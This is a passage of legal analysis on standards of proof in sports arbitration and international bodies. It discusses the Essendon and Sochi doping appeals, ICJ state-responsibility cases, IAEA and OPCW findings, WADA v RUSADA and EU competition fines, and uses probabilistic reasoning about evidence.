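This argument is incomplete. A federation's weak investigative powers make a true charge harder to prove, but they do not make it less harmful to ban an innocent player. This weakness is relevant to the standard if a very high bar would let almost every match-fixer escape and so deter nobody. Each missed violation would then do more damage, because it would encourage others. That is a reason to avoid the criminal standard, but it does not justify a finding on whatever evidence the federation has.

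Concealment has a more direct effect on how a panel should read the evidence. Suppose a well-run conspiracy leaves no direct evidence against 90 per cent of guilty athletes, and there is never any against innocent ones. The absence of direct evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so it hardly helps the athlete. If the conspiracy is careless and leaves no direct evidence against only 30 per cent of the guilty, the ratio is 0.3, which helps him considerably. The absence does not count against him in either case, so a panel would be wrong to treat it as a sign of how well he hid his guilt.

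### Two decisions on the Essendon injections

In March 2015, an Australian football tribunal cleared 34 current and former players in a case about an injection programme that the sports scientist Stephen Dank had run at the Essendon club in Melbourne during the 2012 season. The Australian Sports Anti-Doping Authority (ASADA) alleged that the injections contained thymosin beta-4, a prohibited peptide, but it had no positive test.

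ASADA alleged that a supplier, Shane Charter, had obtained the peptide from China, that a pharmacist had prepared it, and that Dank had injected it into the players. The tribunal was not comfortably satisfied that the substance from China was thymosin beta-4, that the pharmacist had supplied that peptide to Dank, or that Dank had given it to any player.

WADA appealed, and in January 2016 a CAS panel under Beloff found against all 34 players on largely the same evidence and banned them for two years. WADA had asked the panel to weigh the evidence together, as strands in a cable instead of links in a chain. The evidence included consent forms on which players had agreed to injections of "thymosin", a name that could also refer to permitted substances. Players who took doping tests during the season had not mentioned the injections on their test forms.

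The High Court of Australia had drawn the same distinction in a criminal case, *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990). The jury must be sure of any fact that is an indispensable step towards guilt, but it need not be sure of each item in a body of circumstantial evidence, because the items can support one another.

Whether a panel weighs pieces of evidence separately or together can decide a case. Suppose a panel starts with a 10 per cent probability that the players received the drug, or odds of 1 to 9. WADA then presents five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the players received the drug as if they did not. One piece alone raises the probability to only 18 per cent. If the panel discards every piece that is not convincing by itself, the probability stays at 10 per cent. If it combines all five, the odds are multiplied by 32 and the probability rises to 78 per cent, which is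 enough if comfortable satisfaction means 75 per cent.

That result depends on the five pieces being independent. If two of them come from the same witness and amount to one piece, the probability falls to 64 per cent. Lawyers who compare evidence to the strands of a cable can easily count the same evidence twice.

A panel can also find too much proved if it applies the standard of proof to each fact separately. If guilt requires three independent facts and the panel is 80 per cent sure of each, every fact passes a 75 per cent test, but the probability that all three are true is only 51 per cent.

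In the Essendon case, WADA had to prove what was in the syringe and that each player had received it. It did not have to prove the Chinese purchase to show that Dank injected the peptide, because he could have obtained it from someone else. The CAS panel's method was therefore better suited to the question of supply than to the question of individual participation, since evidence that a club ran a doping programme does not show that every player took part. The players' signed consents helped to show individual participation, but whether they were sufficient for all 34 players is open to argument.

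### The sample-swapping scheme at Sochi

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale after the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. None of the 39 Russian athletes whose appeals CAS decided in 2018 had tested positive at the Games. The doping allegations came from Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the Sochi anti-doping laboratory and left Russia in 2015. WADA asked Richard McLaren, who had decided Savic's case at first instance, to investigate them.

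The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2017/A/5379 Alexander Legkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* summarises the scheme McLaren described and the steps the IOC attributed to the athletes. The Russian Ministry of Sport had a list of protected athletes who were to receive the "Duchess cocktail", a mixture of three prohibited steroids. Before the Games, the athletes supplied clean urine in drinks bottles, which officials froze in an FSB (Russian security service) building next to the laboratory. After a doping test, the athlete or a companion sent a picture of the doping control form so that laboratory staff could find the right sample. The conspirators then opened the sealed bottles and replaced the urine with the clean supply. If the clean urine was less dense than the value recorded on the form, they added salt.

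The IOC's disciplinary commission was comfortably satisfied that this had happened. It reasoned that the scheme could not work without the athletes' involvement, so it found them guilty and banned them from future Olympics. CAS heard the appeals jointly and considered the evidence afresh. Unlike the commission, its arbitrators heard Rodchenkov and McLaren testify and answer questions.

The panel accepted much of the IOC's argument about concealment. A successful conspiracy would leave little direct evidence, and the IOC could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. The IOC could therefore ask the panel to fill gaps by inference, provided the panel was comfortably satisfied of the underlying facts.

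But the panel also considered the allegations of the utmost seriousness and required "particularly cogent evidence" that each athlete had been deliberately and personally involved, so proof of the scheme alone was not enough. The panel recognised significant evidence that the scheme existed but declined to rule on the point because it could decide the appeals without doing so.

The definition of the violation caused part of the IOC's difficulty. The IOC did not allege that the athletes had swapped the urine themselves, and the panel thought it unfair to hold them strictly liable for whatever a stranger later did to their samples. An athlete was liable only if he had facilitated the swap, by act or omission, and knew or ought to have known that a swap was likely. If he had the necessary knowledge, it was enough that he had provided clean urine, deliberately left his bottles partly open, or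 sent a picture of the form.

### Alexander Legkov's list, bottles and witness

Legkov, a cross-country skier, won the 50-kilometre race and a relay silver medal in Sochi. His name was on the Duchess List, and a forensic expert attributed multiple marks on two of his bottles to tools. Rodchenkov also testified that he remembered swapping Legkov's samples on 23 February 2014.

The panel found the list insufficient because Rodchenkov had never seen anyone on it take the cocktail. He had also told McLaren that "most" of the protected athletes were on doping programmes. McLaren inferred that some were not, but could not tell which. The list was also incomplete, since the IOC accused some women ice hockey players who were not on it. That omission is little evidence about Legkov, however, because a list that leaves out some dopers can still be accurate about the people it names.

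Rodchenkov's diary contained no mention of the swap on 23 February. His evidence that Legkov had been taking the cocktail came from a conversation with an official, Ms Rodionova, in the autumn of 2013, months before the Games. The panel gave this hearsay very little weight.

The marks on the bottles could have been the strongest evidence, because they did not depend on Rodchenkov's honesty. The IOC's expert, Christophe Champod, had compared marks from forced opening with marks from ordinary use. The panel found several weaknesses in his work:

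- He had not considered other causes, such as damage during transport, which Legkov's expert thought possible.
- His team had mostly tested bottles whose caps were turned 11 clicks or fewer, although a fully closed cap turned 15. When the team forced bottles closed to 12 clicks or more, it left obvious scratches and broke one bottle.
- The test bottles were empty, whereas those in Sochi had been full.
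- His benchmark for ordinary use came from only 11 bottles.
- He assigned every mark to a category and had none for inconclusive marks.

All the athletes said they had tightened the caps fully, and the officials who supervised the tests said they had checked. If so, forcing the bottles open by Champod's method should have left heavier marks than he found. The IOC answered that the athletes had deliberately left the caps loose. But a bottle closed to fewer than seven clicks was liable to leak, so they would have had to stop between about eight and 11 clicks without an official noticing. Champod could show that only one of Legkov's bottles had not been fully closed.

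The panel found no direct evidence that Legkov had provided clean urine or sent anyone his form. His salt levels were normal and nobody else's DNA was in his samples. The IOC argued that the absence of foreign DNA was consistent with a successful swap, but the panel replied that it was equally consistent with no swap, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. Legkov had also trained mostly abroad with foreign coaches before the Games and passed many tests there, though the panel gave this limited weight. The panel was not comfortably satisfied that he had committed any violation.

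Evgeniy Belov, another skier whom the IOC had banned on the same day as Legkov, also won his appeal. The panel again refused to infer that an athlete had broken the rules just because the scheme existed and officials had apparently intended to protect him.

### The salt in Aleksandr Zubkov's sample

The same three arbitrators heard the case of Zubkov, a bobsledder who won two gold medals at Sochi. His case is unusually useful to compare with Legkov's because so much of the evidence was the same.

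| Evidence | Legkov | Zubkov |
|---|---|---|
| Duchess List | Named, insufficient | Named, insufficient |
| Marks on bottles | Multiple, insufficient alone | Multiple, insufficient alone |
| Rodchenkov's memory of a swap on 23 February | Not in his diary | Not in his diary |
| Sodium | No abnormal level | 847 millimoles per litre in one sample |
| DNA | No foreign DNA | Only Zubkov's |
| Result | No violation proved | Violation proved |

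The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel in *CAS 2017/A/5422 Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* compared Zubkov's sodium level with measurements from the 2010 Winter Games in Vancouver. Male athletes there averaged 95.4 millimoles per litre, with a standard deviation of 49.37 and a maximum of 250. The IOC's expert, Michel Burnier, treated anything above 244 as an outlier. Zubkov's level was about 15 standard deviations above the Vancouver average.

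Zubkov's own expert, David Charytan, questioned whether the Vancouver sample was large enough and noted that sodium varies with diet and other factors. But he also said that a level above 450 was unlikely to be natural and that one above 600 was outside what the body could produce. Zubkov's sodium was higher than the body could produce under any limit either expert proposed, so his case, unlike Andrus Veerpalu's growth hormone case, did not depend on exactly where a statistical limit lay.

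The panel reached its finding in five steps:

1. Zubkov's body could not have produced that much sodium.
2. He offered no theory of accidental contamination, so someone had added the salt deliberately.
3. Nobody had a reason to add salt to his original urine, since that would have created a mismatch with the density on the form without hiding any drug. Someone who had replaced the urine did have a reason, because salt could remove a mismatch.
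4. The urine in the bottle was Zubkov's, so whoever swapped it had a supply of his clean urine.
5. He must have provided that urine knowingly, because an experienced athlete would have realised what such a request was for.

The conclusion depended on all five steps, so the panel had to be very sure of each. If it had been 95 per cent sure of each step, given the ones before, it would have been only 77 per cent sure of the conclusion. The first four steps look considerably safer than 95 per cent. The fifth is more open to challenge, because laboratories collect athletes' urine in routine tests and someone might conceivably have kept some. But the panel saw no plausible way to obtain the urine without Zubkov's knowledge, and he had not suggested one.

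The panel also found Rodchenkov's testimony more useful once it had the salt evidence. It would not have found a violation on his word alone, but his account was consistent with the laboratory evidence and supported it. Zubkov's other sample, from 5 February, had a normal salt level. The panel thought this strengthened the case because it made an unusual natural condition an even less likely explanation.

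CAS confirmed violations by 11 of the 39 athletes, including Zubkov, but excluded them only from the 2018 Winter Games instead of all future Olympics. It annulled the sanctions on the other 28.

### Did the panel test the strands together?

The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel in Legkov's case began by asking whether the evidence was sufficient "either individually or collectively". It then went through the evidence item by item and found that no item established the relevant fact to its comfortable satisfaction. Its summary brought the weaknesses together but did not explain how likely a violation was given the list, the marks and the testimony combined. That resembles the approach WADA had criticised in the Essendon case.

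Suppose the Duchess List, after allowing for doubts about Rodchenkov, made it 60 per cent likely that Legkov had taken part. If the marks on his bottles were three times as likely after tampering as without it, they would raise the probability to 82 per cent. If unexplored causes of the marks, such as transport, reduced the ratio to 1.2, the probability would be only 64 per cent. On these invented figures, the result depends almost entirely on Champod's work, which the panel had good reasons to doubt. Rodchenkov's recollection of the swap would add less than it seems to, because someone who distrusted his account of the list would also distrust his memory of the swap.

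The panel may have reached the right result without giving the best explanation of it. Its insistence on individual acts can also be justified on the ground that the list described what officials had planned for Legkov, and nobody should lose a medal only because of other people's plans. But the list named him, so it was better evidence than a statistic that 80 per cent of a team had doped. A panel that weighed the evidence together would have had to explain why the list, combined with the marks on his own bottles, still fell short.

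### Laboratory records in the canoeing cases

McLaren had also found that the Moscow laboratory protected doped athletes using what he called the "Disappearing Positive Methodology", in which staff reported a sample as negative after screening had found a prohibited substance. If a record of the screening survived, investigators could use the sample number to link it to the athlete.

Such records were at issue in WADA's CAS appeals against Russian canoeists, including Nikolay Lipkin, which ended in 2022. A reliable screening result can prove that an athlete's urine contained a prohibited substance, which the Duchess List could not do because it showed only what officials expected him to take. Strict liability applies to the presence of that substance, so WADA would not have to show that the athlete knew what the laboratory was doing.

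The main question is then whether the records are authentic and the screening accurate. A laboratory that falsified reports is not obviously reliable, although it had little reason to invent positive results for athletes it was protecting. A screening is also less thorough than a full confirmation analysis. Lipkin's panel used the same formula about seriousness and cogency as Legkov's, but WADA had a different kind of evidence about the individual athlete.

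### Is a constant standard different from a sliding scale?

CAS panels have not always agreed on that formula. In a 2014 case about the Turkish football club Sivasspor, a panel called comfortable satisfaction "a kind of sliding scale", on which a more serious allegation required a higher level of certainty. The panel in the sailor Dirk de Ridder's appeal, registered the same year, held that the standard stayed the same but a more serious allegation required more cogent evidence. The arbitrators in the Sochi appeals quoted both panels and followed the second. The panel in the *Cesare* match-fixing case also rejected the sliding scale.

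A constant standard of proof makes sense if serious allegations are less likely to be true. The legal blog post *New Zealand’s Briginshaw* (2010) quotes a well-known English statement of this view.

That view does not fit the Sochi appeals very well. The panel recognised significant evidence that a state conspiracy to swap urine samples had existed. Such a conspiracy is unlikely before anyone has seen the evidence, but if it had existed, it was no longer especially unlikely that an athlete on the list had taken part. The panel demanded particularly cogent evidence because of "the gravity of the alleged wrongdoing". If gravity was the only reason, the panel had in effect raised the standard of proof.

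The *Cesare* panel's demand for confidence in the quality of the evidence suggests a better defence. Two cases can have the same probability of guilt but differ in how thoroughly the evidence has been tested. Suppose a panel is 80 per cent sure of guilt in both. In one, it relies on a single informant whom nobody has questioned, so cross-examination could easily change its mind. In the other, many independent sources have survived close examination. A panel could apply a fixed standard of 75 per cent and still refuse to make a grave finding in the first case until someone had questioned the informant.

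The table compares that approach with a sliding scale that requires the panel to be 75 per cent sure of a minor charge and 85 per cent sure of a serious one. The panel is 80 per cent sure in every row.

| Charge and evidence | Sliding scale | Constant bar of 75 per cent, with tested evidence for grave charges |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, untested | Proved | Proved |
| Grave, untested | Not proved | Not proved |
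| Grave, well tested | Not proved | Proved |

The two approaches differ only in the last row. An athlete or a lawyer reading an award can rarely tell whether the case belongs there, because panels do not publish percentages. In Legkov's appeal, the panel criticised Champod's testing of the marks. That fits the constant standard, but the evidence might also have failed a higher one, so the appeal does not show which standard the panel applied.

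The distinction could still be useful to an investigator. Under a constant standard, further testing can turn a failed charge into a successful one even if it leaves the probability of guilt unchanged. On the sliding scale, further testing helps only if it makes the panel more confident of guilt. If CAS panels mean what they say in *Cesare*, they could make the distinction clearer by stating what testing was missing and whether it would have changed the result.

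### The presumption of innocence

Critics of the Sochi proceedings argued that a penalty as severe as losing an Olympic title should require the criminal standard of proof. In 2018 a Moscow court accepted a version of this objection and refused to give effect in Russia to the CAS award against Zubkov, holding that the award was incompatible with the presumption of innocence. Zubkov remained an Olympic champion under Russian law. The IOC replied that the ruling did not affect the CAS award.

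The objection combines the burden of proof with the standard of proof. The presumption of innocence means at least that the accuser has the burden, and in Zubkov's case the IOC did. He had a tactical burden to explain the salt only after the IOC had shown, with support from his own expert, that his body could not have produced it. The presumption does not determine how much proof the accuser needs. Criminal courts usually also require a very high standard of proof because they can imprison people, which CAS cannot do.

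Athletes can also suffer consequences when a charge fails, which is more troubling. CAS's secretary general said the 2018 decisions did not mean the 28 athletes were innocent. That was logically correct, since a charge can go unproved whether the athlete is innocent or guilty. But the IOC then refused to invite the cleared athletes who wanted to take part in that month's Winter Games. Another CAS panel accepted that this was a decision about eligibility rather than a sanction, so the IOC did not have to prove a violation.

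An organiser may reasonably take precautions on evidence that would not justify a punishment. But exclusion from the Games affects a skier in much the same way whatever the IOC calls it. If organisations can exclude athletes by declining to invite them, the standard in Article 3.1 protects athletes less than its wording suggests.

### How closely courts review the standard

CAS has its seat in Switzerland, so a losing party can challenge an award in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court can set an award aside on only a few grounds, including an improperly constituted panel, a lack of jurisdiction, a serious breach of the right to be heard and a conflict with public policy. A factual error, even a serious one, is not enough.

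The Swiss court has repeatedly held that criminal-law ideas such as the presumption of innocence do not determine the burden and standard of proof in disputes under a sports federation's private rules. Public policy remains a limit, as the panel in Savic's case recognised, but a player who argues that his panel should have been 90 per cent sure instead of 75 is very unlikely to succeed. The Essendon players lost in the Swiss court in 2016 on a different question, whether CAS should have reheard their case in full. The court held that they had accepted its jurisdiction to do so.

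The European Court of Human Rights has looked mainly at the procedure used in sports arbitration. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), it held that athletes who have no real choice about arbitration keep their right to a fair hearing. The court found a violation because CAS had refused Claudia Pechstein a public hearing on her disputed blood values, but the court did not decide whether those values proved doping. It treated her case as a civil dispute, and the Convention's express presumption of innocence applies to people charged with a criminal offence.

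The European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment in Caster Semenya's case may lead to closer scrutiny of arbitration awards, since it requires rigorous review when a federation effectively imposes arbitration on an athlete. An athlete could use it to argue that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court must examine how a panel reasoned from weak evidence to a career-ending ban. But Semenya's case concerned eligibility rules, and the judgment set no minimum standard of proof for disciplinary charges. For now, if three arbitrators follow a fair procedure and declare themselves comfortably satisfied, a higher court is unlikely to examine how sure they were.

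## Standards of proof in findings against states and organisations

Doping panels mostly judge individuals, whereas a body enforcing a treaty would usually judge a government or a company, which may control the laboratory, the records and even the territory where the evidence is. International courts and inspectorates have dealt with this imbalance in access to evidence since the 1940s but have not settled on one standard of proof.

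### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, which ruled in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

Britain's gravest accusation was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer named Kovacic, but the court was not persuaded. According to an ICJ summary, a charge of such exceptional gravity against a state would require "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

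Britain argued in the alternative that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because a state's control of its territory may make it impossible for the victim to find direct proof. But the court did not accept that this control shifts the burden of proof, or that a state must answer for every mine in its waters.

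Albania had been watching the strait closely. Naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast and concluded that lookouts at three posts must have noticed the minelaying if they were keeping a normal watch in ordinary weather. The court found that Albania knew of the mines and failed to warn ships. It later ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000.

The court was liberal about the kind of evidence Britain could use, but it still required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. Circumstantial evidence can meet that standard. Suppose the lookouts would have missed such an operation one time in fifty. Once Britain had proved that someone laid mines in front of them, the probability that they saw it would be 98 per cent, even without testimony that they did.

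In his *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov (translation)*, the Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence could ever establish one state's responsibility towards another, and objected that the finding affected Albania's honour. Requiring direct evidence would have protected any state that kept foreign investigators out.

### Genocide charges against Serbia

In 2007, the ICJ ruled on Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia. Citing its Corfu Channel judgment, the court held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive". It had to be fully convinced both that genocide had taken place and that the perpetrators' acts were attributable to Serbia.

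Bosnia also claimed that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish those responsible. For these claims the court required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It held that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duties to prevent it and to cooperate fully with the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Palassis, 2017).

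Bosnia and Britain each failed to prove their gravest accusation but proved a lesser one that was easier to establish. Britain could show that Albania should have warned ships without identifying who laid the mines. Bosnia had to show only that Serbia knew of a serious danger and did not use its influence to avert it, not that Serbia directed the killings at Srebrenica. How the law defines a duty can therefore matter as much as the standard of proof.

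The court was less generous to Bosnia about missing evidence than it had been to Britain. Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and the court declined to order full copies, partly because Bosnia had extensive material from the criminal tribunal. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented because he thought the minutes would probably have clarified Serbia's role. If an applicant needs fully conclusive evidence and a respondent can withhold documents without much risk, the respondent has a strong incentive to withhold them.

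### How the court scales proof to gravity

The ICJ's statute and rules do not specify a standard of proof. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal memorandum on evidence before international courts, counts at least five standards in the court's judgments and notes that the parties do not learn which one applies until the court rules. The court also varies the standard for reasons other than the gravity of the allegation. In 2022, the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million and said that proof of damage called for more flexibility than proof of responsibility.

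Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained about this vagueness in the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States in 2003. She wrote that judges agreed a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence, but that this gave the parties little help. A government that does not know how convinced the judges must be cannot tell whether to spend another year looking for witnesses.

The high standard for grave charges is also hard to justify by the harm of a mistaken finding alone. The ICJ cannot imprison anyone, and it awarded Bosnia no compensation. A false finding of genocide damages a state's reputation and its relations with other states, but clearing a state that did commit genocide is also a very serious error. A standard well above 90 per cent would make sense only if a false finding were many times worse than a mistaken clearance.

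A better practical argument is that states choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction, and fewer would do so if it condemned them on evidence that left substantial doubt. A doping panel hardly has to consider this harm from false findings, because an athlete who wants to compete must accept arbitration.

### Nuclear material that inspectors cannot verify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors report to the director general, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides by vote whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports the state to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA's statute sets no standard of proof for the Board's finding.

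Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement gives the Board a second ground for reporting to the Security Council. The Board may report if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. It does not have to find that the state diverted anything.

The Board used both grounds against North Korea in 1993. Inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and it refused access to two sites that might have held the resulting waste. In June 2025 the Board used both grounds against Iran because Iran had not adequately explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations.

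A finding that inspectors could not verify compliance needs different evidence from a finding that a state cheated. Suppose that 5 per cent of states divert material, and that 90 per cent of those states and 20 per cent of honest ones would refuse access to a sensitive site. Out of 1,000 states, 45 that had diverted material would refuse, as would 190 honest ones with other reasons, such as guarding military secrets. Only 19 per cent of the states that refused would have diverted material. No panel could be comfortably satisfied of diversion on that evidence, but the inspectors would be certain that they had not verified compliance.

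Verification sometimes fails even when nobody has refused a request. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms a year and the error in its annual accounts has a standard deviation of 10 kilograms (1 per cent), a shortfall of 8 kilograms is well within ordinary error. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as seals and cameras, to distinguish theft from measurement error.

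The consequences should therefore depend on which finding the Board makes. Doubt about compliance is a good reason to demand access, increase inspections or suspend a risky activity, but not to punish a state as a proven cheat. A finding based on doubt is also easier to abuse, because an inspectorate can demand the impossible and then say that it was unable to verify compliance. Its demands therefore need to be reasonable and known in advance.

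The IAEA Board has not always treated similar conduct alike. In 2004 it expressed serious concern about South Korea's undeclared experiments, which included enriching a tiny amount of uranium, but did not declare South Korea non-compliant. South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself, so the facts were largely agreed. The Board had to decide how serious they were, and a standard of proof does not help with that.

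### Reasonable grounds in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) separates finding facts from judging compliance. In 2018 its member states told its staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team, which took on the task, cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

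Its first report, OPCW (2020), adopted the "reasonable grounds" standard. To meet it, the team needed a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The report likens this standard to "reasonable suspicion" and compares it with the test for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court.

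That threshold is well below comfortable satisfaction. It suits a body whose work is meant to lead to further proceedings, just as police do not need proof of guilt before they arrest someone. The team also could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and Syria refused to let it visit the sites.

The 2020 report concerned three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on the 24th and the 30th, and that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital on the 25th. The attacks affected at least 106 people.

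The team applied a standard of "reasonable grounds" but seems to have been more confident than that standard required. It described these conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole. In 2010, in the case of the Sudanese president Omar al-Bashir, the International Criminal Court's appeals judges held that requiring a conclusion to be the only reasonable one amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is too much for an arrest warrant. A reader who knew only which standard the team applied would therefore underestimate the strength of its case.

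Even under the low standard, the team could not make every finding that seemed likely. It thought that attacks of this kind happened only on orders from the highest military level, but it made no finding on who gave the orders because it could not reach a definite conclusion about the specific chain of command.

The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the OPCW's staff had, for the first time, formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons. The organisation's Executive Council then asked Syria to declare its remaining weapons and related facilities within 90 days. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights and some other privileges.

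A finding on reasonable grounds thus helped bring about a penalty. But Syria also had a chance to put matters right, and the member states could see for themselves whether it had, so the OPCW did not have to rely only on its investigators' findings about a secret attack.

The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), was the first for which Syria cooperated. After President Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access and original documents. OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and used chemical tests to check whether someone could have staged the attack.

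The team applied the same standard as in 2020. Access gave it better evidence but did not change how convinced it had to be, so readers can see the difference only by looking at the files, samples and witnesses.

### WADA v RUSADA

In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can bring a case against an organisation that has signed the Code, such as a national anti-doping agency. CAS decided the largest such case, *WADA v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)*, in December 2020.

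Richard McLaren's reports on Russian doping led to the Sochi appeals. WADA (2021) explained in a legal note that, after the reports, it wanted the Moscow laboratory's data to prosecute athletes whose positive tests the laboratory had hidden. In September 2018 it made the data a condition of RUSADA's return to good standing. RUSADA and the Russian sports ministry had to ensure that WADA received authentic data by 31 December.

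WADA's team copied the data in Moscow in January 2019. Forensic experts later found extensive tampering in the preceding weeks and during the team's visit:

- On 17 December someone set the system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups of the database and overwrote the free space on the disk so that nobody could recover them.
- In the first nine days of January someone deleted 19,982 files and folders.
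- On 8 January someone replaced the database with an older version and then tried to restore the correct date, but confused the day with the month and set the clock to 1 August 2019.
- Someone had also altered or invented messages between laboratory staff to suggest that Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director who exposed the scheme, had extorted money from athletes.

RUSADA's witnesses described most of this as routine maintenance. Russian experts had said that the system administrator deleted the backups to free space, but about 93 per cent of the disk was already free. The administrator did not appear for cross-examination. A whistleblower had also given WADA a copy of the database, and WADA's experts found traces of the original messages in the deleted parts of the Moscow system. RUSADA's own expert was asked how the traces could have got there if the copy was not genuine, and had no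 explanation.

WADA had the burden of proof, and the compliance rules set the standard at the balance of probabilities. RUSADA argued for the stricter Swiss standard, which the panel in Galabin Boevski's case had applied. The panel in RUSADA's case applied the balance of probabilities but found that WADA had met both standards.

WADA did not accuse RUSADA of changing anything. A federal body, the Russian Investigative Committee, controlled the laboratory at the time. But under the compliance rules, a signatory cannot excuse itself by blaming its government. The panel agreed with WADA that accepting such an excuse would make the system ineffective, because a government willing to sabotage anti-doping work could do so without consequences. RUSADA's director general had written in 2019 that "we were betrayed" and that a declaration of non-compliance was necessary under the rules.

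RUSADA also argued that no test results had been lost. The panel replied that it had to decide whether the data were authentic, so any effect on the results was not strictly relevant. But it accepted that someone had altered three athletes' records, in one case lowering a suspicious testosterone ratio to a normal one.

The duty to deliver authentic data allowed WADA to prove its case. The panel said that, because of the deletions, nobody will ever know how many cheats escaped. WADA could not prove what the missing records would have shown, but it could prove that someone had tampered with the records it received. If a respondent is obliged to preserve and hand over evidence, destroying that evidence is itself a breach, even when nobody can verify what it would have shown. The respondent therefore has less to gain from destroying it.

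CAS found RUSADA non-compliant. For two years Russia could not host the Olympics or world championships, its senior officials could not attend them, and its athletes could not compete under its flag. WADA had asked for four years. RUSADA also had to pay $1.27 million towards WADA's investigation and a fine of up to $100,000. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *CAS Decision outlines RUSADA's control by the Russian State* (2021) reports criticism that CAS had weakened the penalties, but argues that the compliance rules left the panel little choice.

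Article 3.1 requires more proof to ban one skier than WADA needed here to deprive a whole team of its flag, which seems odd. The panel held that the restrictions were not sanctions on the athletes, because nobody had accused them of misconduct. That is a reason to treat the athletes more gently, and the panel did let them compete under neutral conditions, but it hardly explains why less proof should be enough. A stronger defence of the lower standard is that the charge concerned an institution's failure to deliver a result, and WADA did not have to prove that any named person was dishonest.

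WADA later brought another case against RUSADA, over Russian legislation that it considered inconsistent with the Code. Such a case needs little inference, since anyone can compare a statute with the Code. In June 2026 Russia's sports minister said that a new law had resolved the dispute, according to RIA Novosti's *WADA and RUSADA proceedings at CAS concluded* (2026). RIA Novosti reported in August that the minister had told the magazine *Expert* that RUSADA could regain full status that autumn if it passed an audit.

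### Fines on companies in the European Union

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for joining a cartel or abusing a dominant position. It can also fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, but the courts have developed their standard of proof mainly in competition cases.

Regulation 1/2003 places the burden of proving an infringement on the Commission. The EU courts require evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. If the judges are left in doubt, they decide in the company's favour. The EU's Court of First Instance applied that rule in 2006, when it found that the Commission had not proved an agreement among German banks to fix charges for exchanging currency.

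The wording resembles Justice Dixon's "actual persuasion" in *Briginshaw* and sounds stricter than comfortable satisfaction. No court has expressed the standard as a percentage. The regulation says the fines are not criminal, but in *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011) the European Court of Human Rights treated a large competition fine as criminal for the purpose of the right to a fair hearing. The presumption of innocence so has more force here than in Claudia Pechstein's case, which the same court considered civil.

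Cartels operate in secret, so the European Commission may rely on pieces of evidence that support one another, even if none is convincing alone. But the courts limit what it can infer from companies' behaviour. In the *Woodpulp* case of 1993, producers had announced similar prices at similar times. The European Court of Justice held that this proved collusion only if collusion was the only plausible explanation. Economists it had appointed found that the structure of the market could explain the prices, so the court annulled that part of the Commission's decision.

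The standard is lower when the Commission is predicting harm. To block a merger, it has to show that serious harm to competition is more likely than not. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *CK Telecoms* in 2023, after a lower court had required a strong probability. One reason for the lower standard is that nobody can be very sure about a future market. A blocked merger can cost a company more than a fine, so the harm to the company cannot by itself explain why a fine needs stronger proof. Another difference is that a fine condemns the company for something it did.

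Companies can also be fined for obstructing an investigation. In 2006 Commission inspectors sealed a room at the German energy company E.ON overnight and found the seal broken the next morning. The company suggested that cleaning fluid or vibrations might have damaged it. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million, and the EU courts upheld the fine. As with the Moscow data, there was a separate duty to protect the evidence, so the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room or removed a document.

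The table sets out the standards and what can follow from a finding.

| Body | Respondent | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, on charges of exceptional gravity | State | Fully conclusive evidence | Binding judgment, sometimes with compensation |
| IAEA Board | State | None stated; non-compliance, or inability to verify that no material was diverted | Report to the Security Council |
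| OPCW investigators | State, group or individual | Reasonable grounds | Report to member states, which may suspend rights |
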